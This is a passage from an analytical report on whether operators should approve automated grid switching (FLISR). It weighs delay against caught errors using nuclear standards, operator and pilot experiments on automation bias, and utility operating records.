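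The American Nuclear Society (ANS) took a different approach and varied the time with the event. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set minimum times for operator actions after events that shut the reactor down automatically. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, reproduce the times, which came from measurements in simulators:

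| How often the event occurs, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action, with *n* separate manipulations | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + *n* minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + *n* minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 + *n* minutes | 26 minutes |

Lee and colleagues, who work for a nuclear plant designer, argue that a flat 30 minutes is too cautious for the more common events. For one type of pipe break, several Korean plants assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes, while the American design they were based on assumed 10. The current edition of the ANS standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track such times.

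Calculating that operators have enough time does not prove that they will act correctly within it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that a growing number of plants were relying on operators where they should have relied on automatic equipment, or were changing the time allowed for operators to act. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner had allowed 11.3 minutes for operators to switch the emergency cooling pumps from a storage tank to recirculated water. It lacked good evidence that this was enough in the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis left out the mistakes operators might make.

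In its guidance on fires at nuclear plants, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with time left to correct a mistake. If a grid company times only its best operator on a quiet afternoon, it shows that approval is feasible but not that it is reliable.

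The American standard, as the NRC quotes it, also allows a safety-related action to be left to an operator only if a single mistaken manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements. This condition is unrelated to time and becomes important when the action could kill someone.

### Weighing mistakes against delay

If a person does have time to answer, the company still has to decide whether the answer is worth waiting for. Approval pays if

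*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of delay + cost of wrongly refused actions.

Here *p* is the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, *d* is the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and *L* is the loss a wrong action would cause. Both sides are averages per proposal. The company bears the delay on every proposal but benefits only when a proposal is wrong and the operator catches it.

Take the feeder with the tree on it. Approval adds about 4 minutes to the outage for 2,000 customers, which comes to 8,000 customer minutes. Assume that 2 plans in 1,000 are wrong, that operators catch 60 percent of those, and that they never refuse a good plan. Then *p* × *d* is 0.0012, and approval pays only if

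*L* > 8,000 ÷ 0.0012 ≈ 6.7 million customer minutes.

That is a very large loss for one local line, equal to all 2,000 customers losing power for more than two days, or 28,000 losing it for four hours. If a wrong plan overloaded the neighbouring line and 4,000 customers lost power for two hours, the loss would be 480,000 customer minutes, about a fourteenth of what approval would need to prevent. If these figures were right and outages were the only harm, the utility should let FLISR act alone.

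Wrong refusals raise the threshold further. NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment of whether to automate more operator actions in nuclear plants, assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period of an emergency and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. If grid operators wrongly held up 1 good plan in 100, and each refusal cost 2,000 customers another hour, that would add about 1,200 customer minutes per proposal and raise the threshold loss to 7.7 million customer minutes.

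Confirmation is much easier to justify if the system requires it only for plans that raise a warning, such as a missing voltage reading. If 5 percent of those plans are wrong, confirmation is worth the delay once *L* exceeds about 270,000 customer minutes, so the overload on the neighbouring line would now justify it. This is a good argument for Oracle's automatic mode, at least where bad plans raise a warning.

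The length of the check matters too, because a hurried operator catches less. A short check may still be worth keeping even if a thorough one is not. If one minute of review caught 30 percent of bad plans and four minutes caught 60 percent, the first minute would be worth the delay once the loss reached 3.3 million customer minutes. The other three minutes would catch another 30 percent but add three times as much delay, so they would be justified only for losses above 10 million.

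The information an operator can see affects *d* at least as much as the time available does. In guidance on digital control systems, NRC (2024) accepts manual action as a backup only if the displays and controls are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. By that standard, a screen that shows only FLISR's own network model would not be enough. The experiments in the next section measure how often people catch wrong proposals.

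A utility may not know *p* very well either. If it has carried out 1,500 plans without finding a bad one, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 in 1,000 are wrong. At 200 plans a year, collecting that evidence takes seven and a half years. A software update during that time may make the earlier plans a poor guide to later ones, especially if the software uses machine learning.

NRC estimated that automating more actions would cost $72 million and prevent 7,800 man-rem, a measure of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, but warned that a more specific analysis could change the ratio of cost to dose prevented by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. Its staff eventually decided that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern, and they required no new automation. An estimate that uncertain can still help identify which assumption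 deserves more study, but it should not be used to decide a close case.

### When the wrong action could kill a line worker

If the wrong plan would energise a wire that a worker is holding, the utility can measure *L* in customer minutes only by deciding how many of them equal a death. US transport officials value a prevented death at a little over $13 million in their cost-benefit work. If we assume for illustration that a customer minute is worth $1, a death counts as about 13 million customer minutes, roughly twice the threshold for the feeder.

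The case for approval is weaker than this suggests, because *p* has changed as well. Far fewer than 2 plans in 1,000 would electrocute someone. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, the threshold rises to 1.3 billion customer minutes, and under the formula the approval step should be dropped, even though a life is at stake.

The utility can improve this result by requiring approval only when a crew is working near the line. If that is the case in 1 fault out of 100, and all the deadly plans come from those faults, then 1 plan in 1,000 is deadly in that group. The threshold falls to 13.3 million customer minutes, which is close to break-even, and approval delays none of the other 99 outages in every 100.

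Even so, the formula is a poor guide here. With *d* at 0.6, operators would let through four of every ten plans that could kill. An average also does not show that the worker bears the whole risk while other people get their power back four minutes sooner. A better rule, suggested by the nuclear standard's condition about single errors, is that no single mistaken click or bad plan should be able to kill anyone.

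Line crews already largely follow that principle. They open and lock switches on each side of the work, test that the wire is dead, and connect it to the ground so that a mistaken command to re-energize it trips a relay. Approval is still a useful extra barrier, since a crew may have forgotten a step or a customer's generator may be feeding the line from the far end. But workers are less safe if a company keeps the approval step and lets its grounding practice slip.

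### When requests arrive faster than answers

Both calculations so far assume that an operator is free. A control centre with 40 staff who each need 30 seconds to answer a request can handle 80 requests a minute. If 120 arrive each minute during an emergency, a queue forms. These numbers are invented, but Waymo's driverless cars produced a real queue in December 2025.

The backlog grows by 40 requests a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 are waiting. The staff handle 80 a minute, so the newest request waits 15 minutes before anyone looks at it. If each request must be answered within 10 minutes, those that arrive after the first 20 minutes are answered too late. If the emergency then ends and arrivals drop to 40 a minute, the staff need another half hour to clear the backlog, and some of the answers will be about situations that no longer exist.

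The centre could avoid the queue with 60 staff instead of 40, but 20 of them would have little to do on most days. It could also tell its 40 staff to answer in 20 seconds instead of 30, which would clear 120 requests a minute without hiring anyone. The manager would see on screen that the queue had gone, but not that the staff were catching fewer mistakes.

Averages are misleading because confirmation requests do not arrive independently. One storm can bring down twelve lines within an hour, and one blackout can darken hundreds of traffic lights. Such events also leave more customers without service, so each minute of delay does more harm. They may also cut the telephone or radio links that staff use to check what is happening. A company that sizes its staff for an average day will have its longest queues on the days when delay does the most harm.

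Approval may still be worth keeping in emergencies. Suppose a storm makes each plan for the feeder wait 15 minutes in a queue before its 4 minutes of review. The delay now adds 38,000 customer minutes to the outage, and with *p* still at 0.002 the threshold rises to about 32 million. But storms also break sensors and leave the network model out of date. If the share of wrong plans rises to 1 in 100, the threshold falls to 6.3 million, slightly below its calm-day level. The company therefore needs to know whether storms raise its software's error rate by a larger factor than they raise the delay, and a record made up mostly of fair-weather outages will not help much.

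### Why worthwhile checks erode

Suppose the loss from a wrong plan is 10 million customer minutes, so that approval is worth having. The utility makes 200 plans a year, and approval adds 1.6 million customer minutes to its annual outage figures. Operators catch a bad plan about once in four years, and the outage they prevent does not appear in any statistics.

If a manager removes the confirmation step, the outage figures improve at once. The manager will probably look right after the first year, because the chance that all 200 plans are sound is about 67 percent. The chance that every plan is sound for two years is still 45 percent. Removing the step is nevertheless a bad decision on average, and people can make it without being careless or greedy.

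In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the pressures behind such decisions. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. It goes broke if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push it away from the first and workers push it away from the second, so both push it towards the third, while safety campaigns push it back. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on the model, adds that nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies.

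Rasmussen argued that disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge came from "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under cost pressure, not from a coincidence of independent errors. In the ferry company, people in different departments had each tried to save money or time without being able to see the whole operation. A confirmation layer could weaken in the same way. One department might raise the overload limit, another might cut the night shift, and a third might shorten the target response time. Each change may be reasonable without the other two.

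The model is hard to test because it includes no method for measuring the distance to the boundary. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains part of the difficulty for software. Many useful signals are shares of a whole whose parts keep changing. If operators used to spend 20 percent of their shift checking plans and now spend 10, they may have become careless, or the company may have given them a new reporting task. Rasmussen's examples are also skewed toward failures, because investigators study companies after disasters and rarely examine those that were right to cut a check.

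Cost pressure can also increase reliance on operators. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants had trouble with a widely used fire barrier material. According to the NRC, some plants relied on operators to act by hand during a fire, without the regulator's approval, instead of replacing the material or moving the equipment apart. By 2002, an industry representative described such operator actions as widespread. Giving operators another task was presumably cheaper than rebuilding a wall. On a power grid, the operator is often the expensive part, so the same pressure favors removing the operator.

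Rasmussen's account covers whole organisations over years, while the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel looked at the choices people make within a shift. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he argued that people constantly trade efficiency against thoroughness because they seldom have the time or information for both. When the pressure to produce is high, they check less, telling themselves that the work looks fine, or that someone else has checked it or will check it later. Hollnagel did not regard this as misconduct, because the same shortcuts let people finish their work on days when nothing goes wrong.

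Assuming that someone else will check is especially dangerous in a confirmation step. An engineer may accept a weak software test because an operator reviews every plan. The operator, with eleven more plans waiting, may then approve a plan because the software has already tested it. Each has a good reason to rely on the other, but a bad plan can pass both checks.

Hollnagel's principle can explain a mistake after the event, but it gives no way to predict how much checking will be enough. An operator who quickly approves a bad plan was too efficient, and one who studies a good plan while a hospital waits for power was too thorough. The trade-off can also change. A display that puts an independent voltage reading beside the plan could let the operator check it both faster and better.

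Companies can estimate some of the hidden benefit by logging every refused plan, running it through a simulator and recording the loss it would have caused. They can also slip known bad plans into training sessions and count how many the operators catch. A manager who wants to remove the approval step would then have a figure to compare with the 1.6 million customer minutes.

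## Experiments on people who approve automated actions

The calculation for the feeder assumed that operators catch 60 percent of wrong plans. To measure the actual rate, researchers would have to test working operators on a simulator, include some wrong proposals and count how many the operators approve. Researchers have run experiments like this with airline pilots. The closest equivalent for local power grids is a small study in Vermont, in which the only wrong proposal occurred by accident.

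### Six operators in Vermont

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran the study with Oracle and Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility. In *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016) call it the first to look at how automation affects operators' decisions during unplanned outages. The study used conventional automation and took place over four days in the summer of 2016, with six operators, almost three-quarters of those available. Two others had tried out the scenarios beforehand and exposed several software faults, but they could not take part in the experiment because they already knew the outages.

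Oracle loaded a model of the utility's grid into its training simulator. Green Mountain Power did not yet use this software in its control rooms, so Oracle had to train the operators first. Each operator then worked alone in a private room. A former operator briefed him on the weather and the available crews, and played the field crews and other callers from a script. The researchers skipped the time a real crew would spend driving and making repairs. They told each operator to restore power as safely and efficiently as possible, and gave him five outages in random order:

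| Scenario | Intended difficulty | Separate events | Switching operations in the ideal solution | FLISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | 2 | 4 | On |
| 3 | High | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 4 | Medium | 1 | 8 | On |
| 5 | Low | 1 | 5 | On |
| 6 | Low | 1 | 7 | Off |

With FLISR on, the software drew up a switching plan that the operator could accept or reject, so this was a consent arrangement. With FLISR off, he worked out the switching himself. Each trial ended when every customer had power again. The researchers discarded 3 of the 30 trials because of errors in running them.

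*To Err is Human* (Burnham, 2016) lists as one hypothesis that operators would restore power faster with automation than without it. The restoration times did not strongly support this, but the experiment was badly suited to testing it. No operator faced the same outage both with and without the automation software, FLISR, so its effect could not be separated from differences between the outages. For example, Scenario 4 had FLISR and took longest on average, but it also needed the most switching.

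The operators differed a great deal. The researchers had rated each on general expertise and on familiarity with that part of the grid. The only operator rated high on both was slower than average in every scenario, and the only one faster than average in every scenario was rated low on both. Sandia had predicted that experts would be faster.

The slow expert made sure he understood every FLISR suggestion before using it. He was also the slowest at navigating the new software, and interviews afterwards did not establish which caused the delay. With only three experienced operators and three less experienced ones, the difference was not statistically significant. If caution was the reason, the delay came from the checking that a company wants when it requires approval.

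Burnham and colleagues calculated customer minutes for scenario 4 alone, and the operator who took longest to finish did not have the highest total. Two operators finished at almost the same moment, but one rerouted power quickly by remote control, while the other talked to the field crew before restoring each block of customers. To see how much this can affect the total, suppose that 2,000 customers lose power and the last of them gets it back after an hour. If 1,800 have power again after 5 minutes, the total is 21,000 customer minutes. If 500 come back every 15 minutes, it is 75,000. A pause for approval therefore adds the most customer minutes when it comes before the first large block of customers is restored.

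### Proposals as advice, and one wrong plan

In most cases, the operators used the FLISR plan as a guide and did the switching themselves instead of telling the software to carry it out. Many disagreed with one part of the plan for scenario 4, and some sent crews to move switches that they could have operated remotely. In interviews, they said automation was valuable and would be the future of their work, but most expected trust to be a problem.

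Using a plan as a guide forces the operator to think about each step, which helps catch mistakes but gives up much of the speed for which utilities buy FLISR. The operators had only just learned the software, though, and might well have relied on it more after a few months.

In one trial the simulator malfunctioned and offered a plan from a different scenario, which called for switching at a location unrelated to the outage. The operator followed the plan, then needed several minutes to notice the mistake, undo the switching and start on the real fault. This seems to be one of the discarded trials, in which FLISR should have been off. If so, he was one of the three operators with high expertise.

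The researchers were right to exclude the trial from their restoration times, but it is the most informative one about approval. The plan was grossly wrong, and the approval step did not stop it. One case cannot establish an error rate, and the operator did eventually correct the mistake without help from the software.

Several operators seemed to be "racing the clock", in Burnham's words, and made decisions on the screen before speaking to the field crew. Some opened and closed switches just to see what would happen. Sandia took the haste as a sign that the operators had lost awareness of the situation. They could equally have hurried because they had been told to be efficient, or because a mistake in a simulator can't electrocute anyone.

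The study's conclusions go further than its data. Burnham and colleagues write, for example, that under stressful conditions a person working manually "always outperforms the automation". They never ran FLISR on its own, so they could not compare it with a person, and 27 trials are too few to establish "always" in any case. They are much more careful elsewhere in the report, where they call the findings preliminary, say that the data come from one utility, and warn that having so few operators limits any statistical analysis.

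They also analysed 14,776 real outages at Green Mountain Power from August 2014 to October 2015. When an expert was on shift throughout, outages on lines with automated equipment averaged about 32 customer hours, against 88 on other lines. When no expert was on shift, the automated lines did worse between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m., at 133 customer hours against 70, but better at other times, at 29 against 125.

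The report concludes that automation consistently helps experts but helps novices only outside busy periods. This is plausible, because a novice facing a dozen alarms has little attention left for judging a plan. But only a handful of the lines had automated equipment, and the researchers did not know whether it was in use during any given outage. Their statistical method also could not test these differences, so they may be due to chance.

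### Accepting now or waiting

Sandia also built a model to compare an operator who accepts FLISR's plan with one who does not. The model treats the grid as a network of switches and blocks of customers, and counts customer minutes. The researchers chose the times for illustration: 1 minute to approve a plan, 1 minute to move a remotely controlled switch, and 5 minutes to move a manual one. A skilled operator needs 2 minutes to devise his own plan, and a less skilled one needs 5.

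In one example, the remote controls fail. If an operator still follows the FLISR plan, each switch has to be moved by hand. A skilled operator who makes a new plan restores more customers sooner, because he can choose the switches with manual operation in mind.

The other example is a storm that damages two lines. One operator accepts FLISR's plan for the first fault at once, and the software moves customers onto a neighbouring line. The second fault then hits that neighbouring line. The first operator deals with the faults one after the other, and the repairs take 73 and 60 minutes. The other operator sees that the storm is severe and waits 40 minutes for it to pass. He then sends out two crews to work in parallel, and in the model he loses fewer customer minutes.

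Part of his advantage comes from the second crew rather than from approval. Counting only the wait and the repairs, two repairs in sequence take 133 minutes, while waiting 40 minutes and then doing both in parallel takes 113. An operator with two crews who accepted at once could have started the first repair 40 minutes earlier.

Waiting also prolongs the outage unnecessarily if the second fault never comes. Suppose FLISR could reconnect 1,000 customers immediately, so that waiting adds 40,000 customer minutes of outage, and that moving them onto a line that then fails would add an extra 100,000. Waiting reduces the expected outage time only if the chance of a second fault is above 40 percent. An experienced operator looking at the weather radar might judge that chance better than software that deals with one fault at a time, but this is an assumption of the model, so its results are not evidence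 for it.

The second operator's strategy also suits consent better than a veto, because under a veto he could not leave the plan on the screen for 40 minutes. He would have to reject it, perhaps only because he feels that the storm is not over.

### Airline pilots and planted conflicts

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports an experiment designed to find out when consent fails. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, every one with a different planted conflict. Air traffic control sent them clearances, and the pilots had to judge what the aircraft's conventional automation proposed to do in response.

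Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the problem is the clearance itself. It may break a regulation, clash with another restriction on the flight, or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

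The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes real flight computers that delete every altitude restriction already entered for the descent when a pilot selects a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often do not notice the deletion.

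The reason seems to be how people check automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look for what they expect to see instead of scanning all the instruments. A pilot who has asked for a new runway sees it appear and has no particular reason to check the altitudes. A grid operator could make the same mistake with FLISR. The operator would probably check that the plan isolates the damaged section and closes the tie switch, and could easily miss an extra command to open a switch somewhere else.

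Olson reports that nearly 25 percent of pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error on it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. If half of all grid operators opened the right page and three-quarters of those saw the error, they would catch 37.5 percent of wrong plans instead of the assumed 60 percent. For the feeder with the tree on it, a wrong plan would then have to cause a loss of about 10.7 million customer minutes, up from 6.7 million, before approval is worth the delay.

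Approving an action without understanding it can also make it harder to override later. One version of the pilots' equipment loaded clearances into the flight computers automatically. With it, pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late, and some looked for a fault in the autopilot.

Trust had a less obvious effect. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control. A pilot who thinks the controller is always right has little reason to check a clearance. Low trust in the automation also went with poorer detection, which is more surprising because distrustful pilots might be expected to check more. Perhaps they use the automation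 less and do not know how it usually behaves. Given this result, warning operators not to trust their software may not make them better at finding its errors.

More experience did not always make pilots better at detecting problems either. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft type were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the system that loaded clearances. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough flying experience to make up for it. A company that closely monitors only its newest operators could therefore miss those most likely to overlook a problem.

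The experiment also compared text with graphic displays of the clearances. The dissertation's summary lists conflict type, time pressure and trust as influences on detection, but not display format. The cluttered page shows that a bad display can hide an error, but replacing text with a picture may not reveal it, especially if the picture leaves out a change the operator did not expect.

Veto has a drawback too, because the operator must decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. A controller who acts early has little evidence that anything is wrong and may disrupt a flight for nothing, but one who waits for better evidence may have too little time left to solve the problem.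 When the system must wait for his consent, the delay at least gives him time to look for evidence.

### Awareness and automation bias

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), because the results of a single experiment with 30 pilots could be peculiar to one cockpit. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of the work of gathering and analysing information, and choosing and carrying out actions.

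In the meta-analysis, a higher degree of automation improved performance while the automation worked and tended to reduce people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation. *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-Making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Hannigan and Reno, 2015), which presented the Vermont project, cited the meta-analysis for the loss of awareness, but the gain in routine performance is equally part of the result.

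The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. For FLISR, this is roughly the difference between showing operators which section of line is damaged and showing them a finished switching plan. A confirmation layer is the riskier kind of automation. Operators still make the final decision, but the software has already done the work that would have made them understand it. The Vermont operators who used the plan only as a guide may therefore have been doing something useful, even if it was slow.

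Automation does not always reduce awareness. Olson cites other research in which automation may have given pilots a better grasp of the general route and its hazards, because they no longer had to attend to the details of flying. The effect seems to depend on whether automation frees attention when people can use it. Cockpit automation tends to reduce work during the quiet cruise and add work during the busy departure and arrival. Approval requests that pile up during a storm also add work when operators are already busy.

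Olson describes an experiment that looked directly at automation bias, in which Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave pilots a computer aid for planning routes. When the aid did not account for where dangerous weather was heading, the pilots often followed its risky suggestions. This is close to Sandia's storm example, except that here people made the choice, and many did no better than the software.

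Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found two kinds of error among people using a usually reliable automated aid in a simulated flight task. They were more likely than people without the aid to miss events it failed to report. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it, even though they knew those instruments were reliable. Grid operators who have an independent voltage reading may likewise fail to use it.

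According to Olson, research on flight crews found that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, since both people have much the same picture of the situation. Two grid operators looking at one FLISR screen would have the same difficulty. Together they would catch fewer wrong plans than the 84 percent expected if each independently caught 60 percent. A field crew that can see the line would be a better second check than another person in the control room.

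### Operators with AI assistants

All these experiments used conventional automation, so their results may not apply to assistants based on machine learning. Operators could well find it harder to know what to expect from these assistants. An operator can learn that a flight computer always deletes altitude restrictions when the runway changes, because the rule is fixed, but a trained model may handle two similar faults differently, with no written rule to explain why. However, an assistant that adapts well to unusual situations may make fewer mistakes, so fewer could get past operators even if they caught a smaller share.

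The European research project AI4REALNET, which began in 2023, is developing AI assistance for people who control power grids, railways and air traffic, and testing it on simulated networks. Studying the three industries together could help distinguish problems specific to a particular control room from those that occur wherever people approve a machine's proposals.

To learn anything about approval from experiments of this kind, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations on purpose and report how many the operators accepted. An improvement in average delay or outage time would not be enough. If operators with an assistant finish 20 percent faster but accept nearly everything it proposes, the gain could come entirely from the quality of the proposals, and it might be as large or larger without approval. The researchers would also need to test the assistant alone, the operator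 alone and the two together on the same set of problems. Sandia's study lacked this comparison too.

Such an experiment needs more people than control rooms can easily spare. Green Mountain Power, for example, had 14 operators in all. A researcher would need about 95 independent trials in each group to reliably distinguish operators who catch 60 percent of wrong proposals from operators who catch 40 percent. Several trials by the same operator count for less than the same number by different people.

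### What a simulator leaves out

Even a large experiment would measure detection under unusual conditions. Each of Olson and Sarter's eight descents contained a conflict, whereas wrong plans on a real grid would be rare. The figures assumed for the feeder were 200 plans a year, of which 2 in 1,000 are wrong. If five operators shared those plans, each would see a wrong one about once every twelve years. People searching images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them as they become rarer. An operator who has approved hundreds of good plans in a row probably also checks the next one less carefully than a volunteer who suspects a trick.

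Habit is also hard to reproduce in a few days. The Vermont operators were wary of FLISR partly because it was new. After a year of good plans, the same people might approve them in seconds. To measure this, an experiment would have to follow operators for many months and occasionally plant errors, but those errors would keep the operators alert.

The lack of real consequences could bias the results in either direction. An operator who knows that a mistake could kill a line worker might check much more carefully than in the simulator. He might also hesitate over a good plan while a hospital waits for power, or approve a doubtful one because a manager is asking why the lights are still off. A private room without distractions removes most of that pressure.

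These experiments are therefore most useful for showing what makes people worse at detecting errors. The difference between detection under more and less time pressure is likely to hold outside the laboratory, because the simulator's artificial conditions were the same in both cases. Detection rates from a simulator are a much weaker guide to the rates on a night shift. On balance they are probably too high, because planted errors are much more common than real ones.

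### Poor detection and the case for deletion

If people miss so many errors, a company could argue that approval does little and should be removed. The argument has some force. If an operator catches 30 percent of wrong plans instead of 60, a wrong plan has to cause twice the loss before approval is worth the delay. For an ordinary local outage, approval wasn't worth the delay even at 60 percent.

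But when a company removes approval, people still have to find mistakes, and they can do so only after the switches have moved. People are also poor at monitoring automation, and the pilots whose aircraft climbed unexpectedly show how slowly someone may react to an action they did not understand. A company can accept finding mistakes late where they do little harm, but can hardly accept it where a mistake could put power on a wire that someone is repairing.

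The experiments also suggest causes of poor detection that a company can address. Olson, following the design researcher Donald Norman, argues that the problem is poor feedback rather than too much automation. He recommends that systems show what they are about to do and why, draw attention to changes, and present information in a form people can absorb quickly, and that procedures leave people enough time. For FLISR, a useful first step would be to mark every switch whose position the plan would change, including those far from the fault, because pilots most often missed the actions they had not expected.

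Asking operators to approve fewer plans should also help. A senior grid operator told Burnham and colleagues about being "paralyzed with fear" by too many alarms, and routine approvals compete for the same attention. If operators review only the plans that raise a warning, they will also see wrong plans often enough to remember what they look like. However, the wrong plan in Vermont might not have raised a warning.

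The experiments do not show how much these changes would help. Olson and Sarter identified causes of missed conflicts but did not compare a redesigned approval screen with the old one, and the doubtful effect of display format is a reason for caution. A utility could run that comparison fairly cheaply by showing operators the same wrong plans on both screens in its training simulator. If operators caught no more of them on the new screen, the argument for removing the approval step would be much stronger.

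## Operating records before and after a confirmation step was removed

Several companies have removed an approval step from working equipment or added one, and some have published figures. Their records cover real outages and real passengers, but are harder to interpret than simulator results because a company that removes an approval step usually installs new switches or software at the same time.

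### 266 restorations in the United States

The best-known figures come from a 2014 study by the U.S. Department of Energy. It covers 266 operations of FLISR, software that reroutes power around a fault, on local grids between April 2013 and March 2014. The five participating utilities all used conventional automation. For each outage, they estimated how many customers would have lost power without FLISR and for how long, then compared the estimate with what happened.

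| | Operator validated the switching | Fully automatic switching |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimated without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer minutes, estimated without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer minutes, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |
| Typical time to act | 5 minutes or more | Under 1 minute |

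These rows add up to about 18 million customer minutes saved. The study's summary gives 38 million without explaining the difference, so the percentages are safer to use than that figure.

Automatic switching leads by 20 percentage points in the count of customers interrupted, but much of that lead probably comes from how interruptions are counted. The American power industry counts an interruption as "sustained" only if it lasts five minutes or longer, and the study leaves out shorter ones. A utility therefore records no customers interrupted if FLISR reconnects 1,000 homes after four minutes, but 1,000 if an operator reads the plan first and reconnection takes six. Automatic switching finishes well within five minutes, while validated switching takes about five minutes or more. The department gives this as the reason for validated switching's weaker result.

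Customer minutes are a fairer measure, and by that measure automatic switching's lead shrinks to 6 points. The wait for validation could account for most of that. If validation delayed the return of power by five minutes for 55 percent of the customers in the first column, the share that automatic switching spared in the second, it would affect about 127,000 customers. The delay would add about 630,000 customer minutes, or roughly 4 percent of the first column's 15 million. The remaining 2 points are too small to show whether operators chose better or worse plans than the software.

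The two columns also cover different companies. CenterPoint Energy in Houston was the only one that required validation throughout. Duke Energy, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran their systems automatically, and NSTAR in Massachusetts changed over during the project. The comparison is therefore largely between Houston and the other companies' areas. Without FLISR, the average interrupted customer would have waited 65 minutes for power in the validated group and 89 in the automatic one, so the automatic group had more minutes to save. The companies also chose their lines differently. Pepco Holdings put the equipment on its worst-performing feeders, while CenterPoint started with central Houston and the refineries along the ship channel, and added some unreliable lines further north.

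The scoring matters to managers whatever its value as evidence, because regulators commonly judge utilities by SAIFI, the number of customers interrupted in a year divided by the number served, and SAIDI, the total minutes of interruption across all customers divided by the number served. Take a utility with a million customers that makes 200 plans a year, each affecting 2,000 of them. If its operators take six minutes instead of four, the utility records 400,000 more interruptions, and its SAIFI rises by 0.4. Where pay depends on these numbers, managers have a strong reason to drop the check, but an equally strong reason to keep the operator and shorten the check by two minutes, which would also avoid the 0.4 increase.

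The study measured the delay caused by approval, so a utility could cite it as proof that approval is slow. It does not show that approval is useless, because it did not count wrong plans or good plans that operators refused. It therefore gives no figure for the share of proposals that are bad or the share of bad proposals that people catch.

### How NSTAR stopped asking, and what CenterPoint has said

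NSTAR had three modes that closely matched Oracle's disabled, manual and automatic modes. The company used the disabled mode before the project. It then tested all 166 of its restoration schemes in the manual mode, with an operator validating each plan, and moved them to the automatic mode in 2013.

This is a common path. John McDonald, who worked for GE's grid business, wrote in Electric Energy Online that a human operator first tests and approves the logic, and the utility eventually automates it for speed. Approval then serves as a trial period that the utility already expects to end. There is a good case for this if someone decides beforehand how many plans the software must get right. The U.S. Department of Energy does not report how many plans NSTAR's operators saw in the second mode or how many they rejected. If each of the 166 schemes had produced three plans without a mistake, the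 company could have been about 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 in 1,000 were wrong, a limit well above the 2 in 1,000 assumed earlier for the feeder.

McDonald also reports that NSTAR had 506,000 customer interruptions during Tropical Storm Irene in 2011. He credits the automated equipment with restoring power to 232,000 of those customers within an hour. The rest needed field crews and five days of work. But the storm came two years before NSTAR let its software operate switches on its own. If the dates are right, people were still giving the orders when remotely controlled switches restored nearly half the customers within an hour. According to the government study, the same switches let dispatchers restore most customers "usually in less than five minutes". Much of the benefit of FLISR may come from moving switches without sending a truck, and a utility can keep that benefit with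 a person approving each plan.

CenterPoint told the department in 2014 that it planned to go fully automatic too. It first wanted more experience to make sure the field devices and central software were accurate and reliable enough, and it meant to start with a few substations.

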